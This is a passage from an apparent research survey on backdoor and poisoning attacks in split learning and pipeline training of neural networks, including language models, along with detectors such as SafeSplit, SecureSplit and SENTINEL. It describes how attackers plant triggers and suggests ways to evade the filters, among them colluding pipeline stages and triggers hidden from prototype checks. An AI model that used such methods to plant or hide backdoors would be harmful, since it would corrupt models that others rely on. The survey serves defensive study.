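Xi and colleagues say that the gradients of L_attack train the client's layers for the backdoor as well as the main task, but this is doubtful. When the server replaces an activation, it returns a gradient computed from the parrot's triggered image, but the client applies this gradient to its own clean image. Tajalli and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the client multiplies the gradient by the wrong input.

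The server's layers, by contrast, train directly on what is probably a good imitation of the client's response to the trigger, so they may hold most of the backdoor. One could test this by combining the attacked server layers with client layers from just before the attack, but Xi and colleagues report no such experiment.

*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) showed that a server can plant a backdoor without the client's layers having to learn it. The server trains honestly, altering no activation or gradient, and changes its own weights after training ends. An earlier version of the paper, *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning* (2024), calls the method SBAT. Under this report's definitions, the attack is not tensor tampering because it alters only weights, although it depends on tensors that the server recorded during training.

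Dullahan also works in a U-shaped split, where the server receives no labels. The server has public images of the same kind as the client's, about a tenth as many, and proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a surrogate with a discriminator, but moves the surrogate towards the client instead of the client towards the surrogate. It therefore sends the client nothing false.
2. It runs public images through the surrogate with and without the trigger, and finds the positions in the activations where the trigger makes the largest difference. It normally takes the top 50 and records their average values when the trigger is present. These values form the activation trigger.
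3. It sorts its own outputs from training into as many clusters as there are classes. To find the cluster for the target class, it passes public images of that class through the surrogate and its own layers. The centre of the nearest cluster takes the place of the missing label.
4. It adjusts its layers so that activations with the trigger values produce outputs close to this centre. For the activations it recorded from the client, it trains the layers to keep their original outputs.

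The trigger in the images was a 4-by-4-pixel white square. The table shows the attack success rates when the server knew the structure of the client's layers.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 75.4% |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 79.4% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 98.3% | 81.4% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points. When the server didn't know the client's structure, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was around 70% for ResNet50 and 75% for ResNeXt50. In some cases, success also depended on the number of positions in the trigger. For ResNeXt50 on MNIST, the rate varied between about 60% and 99.7%, so an attacker who couldn't test the backdoor might choose a poor number.

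In a test with ResNet50, Pu and colleagues joined the surrogate to the trained server layers and the client's last layers. The resulting model was 55.5% accurate, compared with 81.3% with the client's real first layers. The surrogate was far from a perfect copy, but the attack needs it mainly to show where the trigger appears in the activations and with what values, which is easier than copying the client completely.

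All these experiments used image classifiers. Liu and colleagues include IBAS and the shadow-model attack in their survey of split learning for language models, but success on small images doesn't establish that either attack works on text. The server could, however, use a language model's public weights as a ready surrogate.

### What the client's gradients reveal

Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitOut, their outlier detector, against the attack from *How to backdoor split learning*. It caught the attack in all 100 runs on each of four image datasets, at the tenth gradient, which is the earliest point at which it can decide. Gradients from honest training lay close together, while those from the attack were widely scattered and so easy to recognise as outliers.

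Chronic Poisoning should be harder to detect. In its first stage, which lasted 10 to 50 epochs in the experiments, the server sends only honest gradients, and the later gradients still include the honest loss. Yu and colleagues did not test any detector against it. The closest available evidence is a test in which Erdoğan and colleagues delayed the original hijacking attack until the second epoch. A client that collected example gradients by training on 10% of its data for one epoch flagged every attack, but also every honest run. With half of its data, it caught every attack without false alarms, but with all of its data, it caught only 78% of attacks. A delay of ten epochs or more could make early examples even less useful.

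Xi and colleagues argue that SplitGuard and gradient scrutiny would struggle to detect IBAS because it uses no discriminator and continues to train the main task, but they didn't test this. The argument is reasonable for detectors that average over a batch, since 31 of 32 examples keep their real activations and labels. But the gradient for the remaining example comes from a different image and usually a different label. That gradient may be unusually large until the server's layers have learned the trigger, so a client that compared individual gradients might notice it.

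No gradient check can detect Dullahan, because all the gradients are genuine. Pu and colleagues tested whether the client could disrupt the attack by adding noise to its training images, but the noise lowered accuracy without reliably weakening the backdoor. At the higher of two noise levels, ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.3% to 74.3% even before the attack, while the attack's success rate rose from 75.4% to 83.3%. For ResNeXt50, the success rate fell from 79.4% to 68.5%.

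### Keeping the labels and testing the finished model

Keeping the labels on the client should block IBAS in its published form. The server could still replace an activation with one from the parrot, but the client would compute the loss with the real label. The model would then learn to associate the trigger with the correct labels of unrelated images instead of y*. The surrogate-client attack also needs the server to compute the loss.

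Pu and colleagues say that the earlier server attacks work only when clients share their labels, and Liu and colleagues also consider attacks without labels much harder. Neither claim rests on a direct comparison. A discriminator doesn't need the client's labels, so the shadow-model attack might be adaptable to a U-shaped split. Dullahan already shows that withholding labels isn't enough to stop a server from planting a backdoor.

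A client can also test the finished model on images it kept out of training. This could reveal the five-point loss of accuracy from Chronic Poisoning, if the client knows what accuracy to expect. The test would probably miss IBAS with the BadNet trigger, which lowered accuracy by about one point, and most cases of Dullahan. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so good accuracy on them doesn't rule out a backdoor.

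Pu and colleagues recommend examining the server's layers after training but don't test a way to do this. The papers on Chronic Poisoning and IBAS report no search for unknown triggers either. Such a search would require the server to hand over its layers, or at least to answer many queries.

A client that receives the whole model could try to remove a backdoor by retraining part of the model on clean data. Tajalli and colleagues tested this on their most successful backdoor, which had worked on every triggered MNIST image. Retraining only the final layer on clean digits lowered the success rate to 57.4%, with clean accuracy at 99.5%. Retraining that layer for other tasks lowered the success rate further, to 0.25% for handwritten letters and 3.2% for clothing. The papers on the stronger attacks don't report this test, so it is unclear whether those backdoors would survive it.

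## Defences against malicious clients (2025–2026)

Researchers have studied dishonest clients for longer in federated learning than in split learning, and most of the defences they developed compare the clients' updates. In Krum, for example, every client starts a round from the same weights and sends back an update u_i. The server scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours,

score(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖², summed over the updates u_j closest to u_i,

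and keeps the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum keeps several. These methods often work well against backdoors. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of backdoor attacks on federated learning, found that Multi-Krum and two other defences held attack success below 3% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, between 3.0% and 27.7% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the attack and the defence.

### Why robust averaging does not carry over

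When clients take turns, their updates aren't comparable because each client starts from the model its predecessor left. Even two clients with identical data would produce different updates. Waiting until the end of the round to check the updates doesn't help either. If the third of ten clients plants a backdoor, the next seven train on top of it, and the server may have to discard the work of all eight.

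In vertical split learning, the server receives one activation from the bank and one from the shop for each customer. These describe different features, so the server can't reject one for disagreeing with the other. It can compare activations across customers, but these are supposed to differ. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used two federated defences, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, to compare activations in this way on CIFAR-10. VILLAIN, the attack that adds a trigger to activations, succeeded 76% of the time without a defence, 57% with trimmed mean and 48% with Multi-Krum, which also lowered ordinary accuracy from 84% to 77%.

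In split federated learning, the fed server can compare only the weights of the clients' layers, so Krum has the same weakness as the median. In the digit experiment by Xie and colleagues, Krum raised accuracy to 92.0% when malicious clients poisoned their data, but lowered it from 91.9% to 77.9% when they altered their activations. FLTrust, which compares each client's update with one computed on trusted data, lowered it to 30.1%.

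### SafeSplit

Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, avoid comparing clients directly. Their defence is for the U-shaped split with clients that take turns. The server watches how its own layers change and returns to an earlier version if a change looks suspicious. Let B_t be the server's layers after turn t, and N the number of clients. After each turn, the server does the following:

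1. It stores B_t and keeps the last N versions.
2. For each stored version, it computes the change B_i − B_{i−1} and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. It keeps only the slowest waves, or low frequencies, and calls the result S_i.
3. It computes the distances ‖S_i − S_j‖ between versions. The frequency score of version i is the sum of its N/2 + 1 smallest distances.
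4. It computes the angle between each pair of versions, θ_ij = arccos(B_i·B_j / ‖B_i‖‖B_j‖), and combines the N/2 + 1 smallest angles for version i into one value, θ_i. The rotational distance is the rate at which this value changes, R_i = [θ_i(t) − θ_i(t−1)] / 2πΔt.
5. It accepts the versions that are among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both measures.
6. It goes back from the latest version until it reaches an accepted one. The next client continues from there, using the first and last layers that belong to that version.

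With ten clients, six versions pass each test, so at least two pass both and the server always has a version to return to. A client whose work the server rejects can take part again in the next round.

A backdoor trains the model to mislabel inputs it would otherwise get right, so Rieger and colleagues expect malicious clients to change the server's layers more than honest ones do. They examine low frequencies because neural networks tend to learn these first. But the studies they cite are about the function a network computes, while SafeSplit transforms a grid of weights whose order within a layer is largely arbitrary. The angle is easier to interpret because it measures how far training has turned the weights, regardless of their overall size, but the support for both measures is mainly experimental.

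In most of these experiments, two of the ten clients were malicious and had poisoned 75% of their training data. The trigger was a coloured rectangle or, in the "semantic" attack, a striped background behind a car. The semantic attack aimed to make the model label such cars as birds. Each cell shows attack success followed by ordinary accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | SafeSplit |
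|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3 / 66.6 | 0.0 / 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100 / 66.6 | 0.3 / 66.4 |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8 / 83.0 | 3.4 / 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3 / 76.8 | 0.1 / 76.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), rectangle | 30.0 / 58.0 | 0.6 / 63.7 |

SafeSplit also kept the attack's success rate at 0% on CIFAR-10 when up to 40% of the clients were malicious. Rieger and colleagues adapted Krum and two other federated learning defences to split learning, but none of them stopped the attack.

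They also tried attackers who knew about the defence. These clients minimised

L = αL_class + (1 − α)L_ano,

where L_class trains the model on the partly poisoned data and L_ano is the distance that SafeSplit measures. Some of the attackers even knew the server's current weights, which the threat model rules out. The success rate was still 0% whether they disguised the rotation, the frequencies or both. In another attack, the clients trained the backdoor only into their own last layers, which the server can't see. This failed even without a defence, but in the main CIFAR-10 network those layers held only 5,130 of 11.2 million weights.

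The threat model lets malicious clients alter activations and gradients, as long as they make up less than half of all clients. In the experiments, however, the malicious clients poisoned their own data and sometimes changed their loss. A client that sends chosen activations and gradients controls the server's update more directly, and might find an update that passes both tests. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) covers clients that distort activations or alter the gradients they receive, but it is designed to protect accuracy in sequential training and requires a known limit on the number of malicious clients.

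After 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 without any attack, the model reached 66.6% accuracy with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it, a modest loss. This is probably because only six of ten versions can pass each test even when every client is honest, so the server sometimes discards good work. The running time grows in proportion to the number of clients. The server must also store N copies of its layers. Ten copies take about 450 MB for the ResNet-18 in these tests, but would take 140 GB for a language model with 7 billion weights in 16-bit precision.

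Dou and colleagues got worse results when they ran SafeSplit against the same kind of attack with ten clients, two of them malicious. The backdoor succeeded 32% of the time on CIFAR-10, 27% on CINIC-10 (a larger set of similar images), 23% on MNIST and 15% on ImageNette. They were testing a competing defence and do not explain the difference from the original 0% on MNIST, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the results suggest that SafeSplit's effectiveness may depend on details of the training.

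### Making clients check their own layers

SafeSplit can't inspect the layers that clients keep. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with SafeSplit, has the clients check these layers themselves. Each client receives three earlier versions of the client-side layers, trains a fourth, and scores all four by adding up the absolute values of the low-frequency components in each update. It removes the version with the highest score and recommends the one with the lowest to the next client. To keep training moving, it favours newer versions by multiplying the newest one's score by 0.7 and dividing the oldest one's by 0.7.

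A malicious client could lie about the scores, so each client must also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The server and the next client both verify the proof, and if it fails, they can tell which client cheated.

Sheybani and colleagues report that ZORRO keeps attack success below 6% and adds less than ten seconds of computation for a million client-side weights. It doesn't require an honest majority, but it needs at least one clean model to start from. The proof establishes only that a client scored its update correctly, so a client can still train on poisoned data and look for an update with a low score.

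### SecureSplit

The defence that Dou and colleagues propose, SecureSplit, is for vertical split learning. It treats poisoned activations as a minority among the training records and tries to make them stand out. The attacker controls one or more clients, has a few labelled examples, and may poison either its data or its activations. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It combines the clients' activations for each record into one vector, normally by concatenation.
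2. It compresses the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. It expands the result to the original number of dimensions with a polynomial transformation, which exaggerates some of the distances.
4. It takes the median of each coordinate to find a central point, Λ.
5. It finds the smallest radius R around Λ that contains at least half of the records, and enlarges it to R_adp = [1 + 1/(α + σ)]R, where σ is the variance of the transformed vectors and α is normally 1.5.
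6. It trains only on the records within R_adp.

This method therefore takes its majority vote among records. Because 1/(α + σ) is at most 2/3, the final radius is never more than 1.67 times the radius that contains half of the records. If the vectors are widely scattered, the two radii are almost equal, and the server can lose nearly half of its training data.

The expansion can make existing differences easier to detect. Dou and colleagues say it restores detail lost in the compression, but it can't recover information because the server computes it from the two compressed values alone. The transformation seems to matter, since VILLAIN succeeded 61% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the server instead kept the half of the original vectors closest to their median, compared with 6% for the full method.

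The main experiments used four clients, one of them malicious, and poisoned 1% of the activations. The table gives attack success and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 as percentages. It includes VFLIP, an earlier filter for vertical split learning, for comparison.

| Attack | No defence | VFLIP | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76 / 84 | 17 / 76 | 6 / 85 |
| Label inference with a fixed replacement trigger | 72 / 82 | 9 / 74 | 5 / 85 |
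| BadVFL | 47 / 80 | 13 / 76 | 4 / 85 |
| Trigger vector replacing the activation | 72 / 83 | 9 / 73 | 7 / 83 |
| Adaptive attack | 79 / 83 | 15 / 76 | 8 / 87 |

With SecureSplit, attack success rates were between 2% and 9% across all four datasets (CIFAR-10, MNIST, CINIC-10 and ImageNette), lower than with any of the seven other defences. When three of the eight clients were malicious on CIFAR-10, the rates were between 4% and 7% for the existing attacks and 14% for the adaptive one. Dou and colleagues describe the extra running time as minimal.

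The higher ordinary accuracy is surprising, because removing records normally lowers accuracy slightly. The tables cover only training under attack, so they don't show how much the filter lowers accuracy without one.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows Λ and R_adp and uses a binary search to find the strongest trigger that stays within the radius. If these triggers pass the filter, the 8% success rate presumably means they are too weak to teach the model a backdoor. Dou and colleagues don't say whether the triggers were equally weak when the attack succeeded 79% of the time without a defence. The search also varies only the trigger's strength, but an attacker could look for a different pattern that the transformation places near the centre.

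### ProtoGuard-SL

A single central point is a crude reference when records belong to different classes, because an honest aeroplane may be far from the median of all images. Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, use the server's labels to compare each record with others of its own class. Their threat model is also a malicious client in vertical split learning that poisons its data or its activations. The server takes these steps:

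1. For each class c, it takes the median of each coordinate of the activations with that label. The result is the class prototype, p_c.
2. It describes each activation E_k by its cosine similarity to every prototype, v_k = [cos(E_k, p_1), cos(E_k, p_2), …].
3. It finds the median of these descriptions within each class, μ_c, and scores each record by its distance from it, s_k = ‖v_k − μ_c‖.
4. It computes p_k = (m_k + 1) / (n_c + 1), where n_c is the number of records in the class and m_k is the number whose score is at least s_k, including the record itself.
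5. It keeps the record if p_k is greater than a threshold, α, which is normally 0.5.

The third step uses relations between classes. A cat sample may resemble the dog prototype more than the lorry prototype, and a poisoned cat sample may not follow this pattern.

With four clients, one of them malicious, and a poison rate of 5%, VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 6%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 80% to 83%. The trigger-vector attack's success rate fell from 95% to 5%, and BadVFL's from 89% to 3%. Attack success rates also fell to between 4% and 8% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on a table of bank customers.

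These results depend on discarding a lot of data. In a class of 99 records with different scores, the rule keeps the 50 least unusual and removes the other 49, whether or not any are poisoned. The table shows the results for other values of α. The second column is calculated from the formula, and the other figures are percentages.

| α | Share of each class kept | VILLAIN: success / accuracy | Trigger vector: success / accuracy | BadVFL: success / accuracy |
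|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 70% | 68 / 74 | 69 / 74 | 46 / 82 |
| 0.5 | About 50% | 6 / 83 | 5 / 85 | 3 / 84 |
| 0.7 | About 30% | 5 / 82 | 7 / 82 | 4 / 83 |
| 0.9 | About 10% | 9 / 57 | 4 / 52 | 3 / 52 |

Removing 30% of each class does surprisingly little against 5% poison, possibly because the poison is concentrated in a single class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if the poisoned 5% of records are all in the target class, they make up half of it. Removing 30% of that class would then leave at least two-fifths of the poison, while removing 50% could eliminate it. The paper doesn't say how the poison was distributed. If this explanation is right, an attacker who poisoned slightly more of the class could also control its median.

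Shui and colleagues tested three existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade their filter. The filter's formula suggests how an attack could do so. With prototypes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), for example, the filter can't distinguish the activations (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0, 2), because they have the same length and the same similarity to both prototypes. The server's layers can distinguish them and could learn the difference as a trigger. When the server concatenates activations, the attacker's part of each prototype is the median of its own activations for that class. An attacker that has inferred most of the labels could estimate these medians and hide a trigger in directions perpendicular to them.

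### Clients with unusual data

All these methods look for something unusual, and honest clients can be unusual too. *LightSplit* (2026) includes a detector that needs no labels. It flags a client when the server's outputs for that client are more than three standard deviations from the average. When ten clients held nearly identical mixes of data, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attackers and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89. With very uneven data, it was 0. The malicious client was still the most unusual, but honest clients varied so much that the malicious client no longer crossed the threshold.

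TOFD, a defence by Xie and colleagues (August 2026), is designed to allow for such differences in split federated learning. For each class, the main server compares the distribution of a client's activations with that of earlier activations it considered clean. It first trusts the clients close to the median distance. It then readmits a suspicious client if adding that client shifts the trusted group's distribution no more than removing a trusted client would. The server removes individual activations, rather than all data, from clients still under suspicion. It also trains a second model on the removed activations and pushes its own predictions away from that model's.

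In the digit experiment with uneven data, TOFD raised accuracy from 75.0% to 92.1% when attackers altered activations, and from 10.3% to 90.1% when they poisoned data. When attackers combined the two methods, accuracy was 91.0% with 5% of clients malicious and 79.1% with 25%. Attackers who kept their shifts within the readmission limit partly evaded the filter and reduced accuracy further, though TOFD still did better than the strongest alternatives. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't establish whether TOFD stops backdoors.

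### What the defences take for granted

| Defence | Arrangement | What it compares | What must be honest | Filter uses labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSplit | Sequential, U-shaped | Versions of the server's layers | Server and most clients | No |
| ZORRO | Sequential, U-shaped | Versions of the clients' layers | Server and one starting model | No |
| SecureSplit | Vertical | Activations of all records | Server and most records | No |
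| ProtoGuard-SL | Vertical | Activations within each class | Server and most records in each class | Yes |
| TOFD | Split federated | Clients' activations in each class | Servers and most clients | Yes |

Rieger and colleagues argue that the server can be trusted because its operator has a reputation to protect, while clients may be anonymous phones. But anonymity also undermines the assumption that most clients are honest, because one attacker could register many phones. In vertical split learning, the assumption that most records are clean is easier to justify, since an attacker who poisoned most of them would probably damage the model noticeably. A clean majority is much harder to guarantee within a rare class. If only 20 of a bank's customers committed a certain kind of fraud, an attacker could corrupt half the class by falsifying ten activations.

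### Next-token training

ProtoGuard-SL and TOFD need labels, so neither can run on the server in a U-shaped split. In a two-part split, the server receives the next tokens as labels, but these make poor classes. A batch of 4 texts of 1,024 tokens has 4,096 positions, while the vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens, so most tokens never appear and many others appear only once. When a token appears once, its prototype is that one activation, so the deviation is zero, p_k = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1, and ProtoGuard-SL accepts the activation whatever it contains.

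Collecting activations over many batches would give more examples of each token, but the same token can follow very different words. "The" comes after "in", "because" and "opened", and the first few layers of a language model may represent these contexts quite differently. A prototype for "the" would average these representations. These defences fit text classification much better, because it has only a few labels and each document gets one.

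SecureSplit can work without classes, but only if activations from honest clients lie close together after its transformation. A rare drug name in a clinic's notes, for example, could look like an outlier. The server also can't simply remove one token, because later layers use each token to process the others. It would have to discard the whole passage or find a way to replace the activation.

SafeSplit's measures require neither labels nor classes, so they are the easiest to apply to text. They assume that a backdoor contradicts what honest clients teach the model, but a trigger phrase that no honest client uses may contradict very little. Honest clients, such as a law firm and a clinic, could also change the server's layers in quite different ways. SafeSplit has nothing to measure in systems that freeze the server's layers, such as the one by Jin and colleagues. Any backdoor in such a system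 must be in the clients' adapters. ZORRO could in principle inspect these adapters, although Sheybani and colleagues designed its scores for ordinary weights.

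## Corrupted signals in pipeline training of language models (2023–2026)

Most defences against malicious clients rely on a server that can compare what different clients send, or at least many records from the same clients. A pipeline stage, however, receives one tensor from the previous stage and has to use it immediately. If that tensor is corrupted, the error spreads to every later stage, and the returning gradients carry it back to the earlier ones.

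### Where strangers' machines exchange activations

Petals and SWARM both pass activations between machines with different owners, but a false tensor does more lasting damage in SWARM. Volunteers in Petals run frozen layers, so a dishonest volunteer can only corrupt the work of whoever is using those layers at the time. In SWARM, the workers train the shared model, so an error ends up in weights that everyone uses.

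In SWARM, as Dolatabadi and colleagues describe it, "trainer" nodes relay activations between workers, which don't exchange them directly. A trainer sends a micro-batch to a first-stage worker, collects the result, and forwards it to a worker at the next stage. After the last stage, it relays the gradients back through the stages. It chooses workers by their speed and current load, so a malicious worker's output can reach any worker in the next stage, whereas in a fixed pipeline it always reaches the same one.

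Some projects also have a commercial reason to use pipelines. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that participants in a joint project can earn money from a model only if none of them can take a full copy. In their design, each participant holds only a few layers. Neighbouring stages regularly multiply their weights by random matrices that cancel out within the model but make weights collected at different times incompatible. This protects the model against theft but does not stop participants from sending false signals.

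In all the experiments below, the researchers controlled every machine and played the attackers themselves.

### Why workers are hard to compare

Lu and colleagues explain why the defences from federated learning don't carry over to pipeline training. Many projects can run only one pipeline, so no stage has a counterpart to compare it with. Activations also vary more with the training data than gradients do, so an average of several workers' activations is a poor guide to what any one of them should send. A pipeline also needs more checks. With 16 stages, signals cross 15 boundaries in both directions, so every micro-batch would need 30 checks.

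Running several copies of each stage is of limited help in detecting tampering, because the copies have the same weights but process different texts. If one worker receives a recipe and another a court ruling, their activations should differ whether or not either worker cheated. An error can also grow as it passes through the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that it may become noticeable only several stages later, when an honest worker would get the blame.

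### Flipped activations and random gradients

Lu and colleagues tested two simple attacks in December 2023, and a version of their paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They fine-tuned several language models in a single pipeline of six computing devices. In each attacked step, the attacker controlled one randomly chosen middle stage, never the first or last. In the forward attack, that stage reversed the sign of its activations. In the backward attack, it returned random numbers from a standard normal distribution in place of the gradient.

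The table gives the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 41 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 41 equally likely tokens. The percentages are the share of training steps that the attacker disrupted.

| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 30% | Forward, 70% | Backward, 30% | Backward, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
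| OPT-350M, scientific abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, WikiText | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, scientific abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At 70%, the attacks ruined the model in every case except the forward attack on OPT-350M with WikiText (text from Wikipedia), which less than doubled the perplexity.

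The results at 30% are erratic. Perplexity rose to 989 in one of the twelve cases but was lower than without an attack in seven. Lu and colleagues suggest that the honest steps outweighed the false ones. They also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's values to stop it from memorising its training data. The models overfitted badly as a result, and occasional false steps may have limited this much as dropout would.

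If that is right, the models trained without an attack are a weak baseline. An attack could look harmless only because it interrupted training that had already gone on too long. The perplexity before fine-tuning would help settle this, but Lu and colleagues don't report it.

### Recomputing the previous stage

In their defence, stage i uses its copy of the previous stage's layers to check stage i − 1 as follows:

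1. Stage i − 1 sends stage i both the input it received and the output it computed.
2. Stage i runs its copy of the layers on that input and compares the result with the output.
3. Stage i − 2 also sends its output directly to stage i, which checks that stage i − 1 reported its input truthfully.
4. If anything doesn't match, stage i raises an alert.

The stages check gradients in the same way, in the opposite direction.

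An alert doesn't identify the dishonest stage, which could be i − 2, i − 1 or i. Lu and colleagues therefore add a trusted central server that relays every tensor, which leaves only stages i − 1 and i as suspects. The server skips both for that step and sends the output of stage i − 2 straight to stage i + 1. They took this idea from stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. Skipped stages don't update their weights, so a neighbouring stage must also leave unchanged any layer whose original or copy is in a skipped stage.

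With the forward attack in half of all steps, OPT-350M's perplexity on OpenWebText was 3,564 without the defence and 34.9 with it. The defended model also did better than the one trained without an attack, which had a perplexity of 41.4, and the same was true in all eight combinations of model and text. For Bloom-560M on scientific abstracts, perplexity was 22.5 under attack and 67.2 without one. Lu and colleagues again point to overfitting, since skipping layers has a similar effect to dropout. Measuring how much the skipping reduces quality would require a comparison with a well-regularised model.

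Recomputation has a big advantage over the statistical defences, because it checks the calculation itself. A false tensor can't pass just because it looks normal. (The comparison may still need a small tolerance, since different graphics cards can round numbers differently.)

However, the defence requires each stage to store and run two sets of layers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the extra memory and slower training but don't measure them. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that the defence halves throughput, but they got this figure by halving their own system's speed, not by running the defence. Each participant also receives a second stage's weights, which would be unwelcome in a project like the one Long and colleagues describe.

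Two neighbouring attackers could also defeat the check. Suppose stages 5 and 6 work together, and stage 5 sends a false output. Stage 6 should raise the alert, but instead it raises none and computes correctly on the false tensor. Stage 7's check then passes, because stage 6's output is correct for the input it received, and that input matches what stage 5 sent. The experiments don't cover this case because the attacker controlled only one stage at a time.

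### Comparing signals with a moving average

Dolatabadi and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research designed SENTINEL to check workers without repeating any of the model's calculations. The system places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the tensors that a stage has sent and looks for workers whose tensors are unusually far from that average.

Let h_t^(r) be the activation tensor that worker r sends at step t, and d the number of workers running that stage. The average is

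m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β) · (1/d) Σ_r h_t^(r).

The constant β determines how slowly a tensor's influence on the average decays. In the main experiments, β was 0.9 for activations, so a tensor's influence falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 22 steps. The verifier keeps a second average for gradients, with β = 0.8, and leaves suspicious tensors out of both.

Since the tensors in the average come from many different texts, it can't predict the activations for any particular one. It only captures what they have in common. The verifier compares each new tensor h with the previous average m in four ways:

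- the mean absolute difference, which is the average of |h_j − m_j| over all positions j;
- the normalised Euclidean distance, which is the average squared difference after rescaling both tensors to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1;
- the sign flip ratio, which is the share of positions where h and m have opposite signs;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both tensors onto random directions and measures how far one set of projected values would have to move to match the other.

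The method flags a worker if any one of four distances is unusual. In a test with mixed attacks, using all four distances caught 92.3% of attackers, and 16.3% of the flagged workers were honest. The best single distance, the mean absolute difference, caught 88.9% of attackers, and 28.9% of the workers it flagged were honest.

### Setting the threshold

Honest tensors also vary, and by how much changes during training. The verifier therefore keeps the distances it considered normal over the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles, q₁, q₂ and q₃. It flags a new distance Γ if

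|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁).

The verifier adjusts k to keep false alarms near a target rate, which was 0.01% for activations in the main experiments. With eight workers and 100 steps, there are only about 800 past distances, so the verifier widens the limits until almost none of those distances would have set off an alarm.

The rule also flags tensors that are too close to the average. This catches lazy workers that send back the average itself, which has a distance of zero.

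The verifier immediately bans a worker that exceeds the threshold by a factor of 100. Otherwise, it bans a worker after five violations and removes one violation from the worker's record after every 100 clean steps. If it flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats this as a change in training itself and clears the flags.

### Stopping one error from causing others

When a worker sends a false activation, honest workers later in the pipeline also produce strange outputs. To avoid blaming them, the first verifier to detect the problem alerts the later verifiers, which ignore anything unusual in that batch and leave the batch out of their averages. The batch still continues to the last stage, so the attacker sees nothing different.

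During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the gradients for that batch with the moving average of earlier ones. If a worker sends a false gradient, the stages before it receive the average as well. Training therefore loses most of the benefit of one batch but doesn't have to stop.

SWARM's random routing makes this harder. Each trainer acts as a verifier and keeps its own averages, and an undetected malicious worker can distort the averages of every trainer that uses it. The trainers may then flag the honest workers at that stage. All trainers share a record of violations and bans. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that training was more stable when the trainers replaced suspect gradients with zeros.

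### What SENTINEL caught

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from scratch on C4, a collection of web text. The model had 16 stages with eight workers each, all simulated on a few computers. Two workers in each attacked stage were malicious, and about a quarter of the attackers became active at a time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, and the attacks began after 1,000.

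The table shows the loss on text kept out of training. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82, a perplexity of about 46. In its strongest version, "disguised noise" means random numbers with roughly the same mean and spread as the true tensor.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Share of banned workers who were malicious | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
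| Activations: all signs flipped | 100% | 100% | 3.824 | 4.109 |
| Activations: from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 88.9% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Activations: true values plus noise | 91.7% | 84.6% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Activations: disguised noise | 100% | 100% | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| Gradients: all zeros | 100% | 100% | 3.829 | 3.942 |
| Gradients: from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Gradients: true values plus noise | 100% | 100% | 3.828 | 10.813 |
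| Gradients: disguised noise | 79.2% | 100% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients: all signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |
| Gradients: 30% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 3.944 | 3.933 |

A loss of 11.761 corresponds to a perplexity of about 128,000, which is roughly the number of tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. After the workers sent zeros, the model did no better than random guessing. SENTINEL banned these workers after six or seven steps on average, and the final loss was as low as in normal training.

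Flipping the sign of every activation did much less damage here than in Lu and colleagues' experiments. With no defence, it raised perplexity only from 46 to 61. One likely reason is that Lu and colleagues had a single pipeline, so an attacked step contained only corrupted data. Here, other pipelines processed clean batches at the same time, and the workers averaged the resulting weight gradients.

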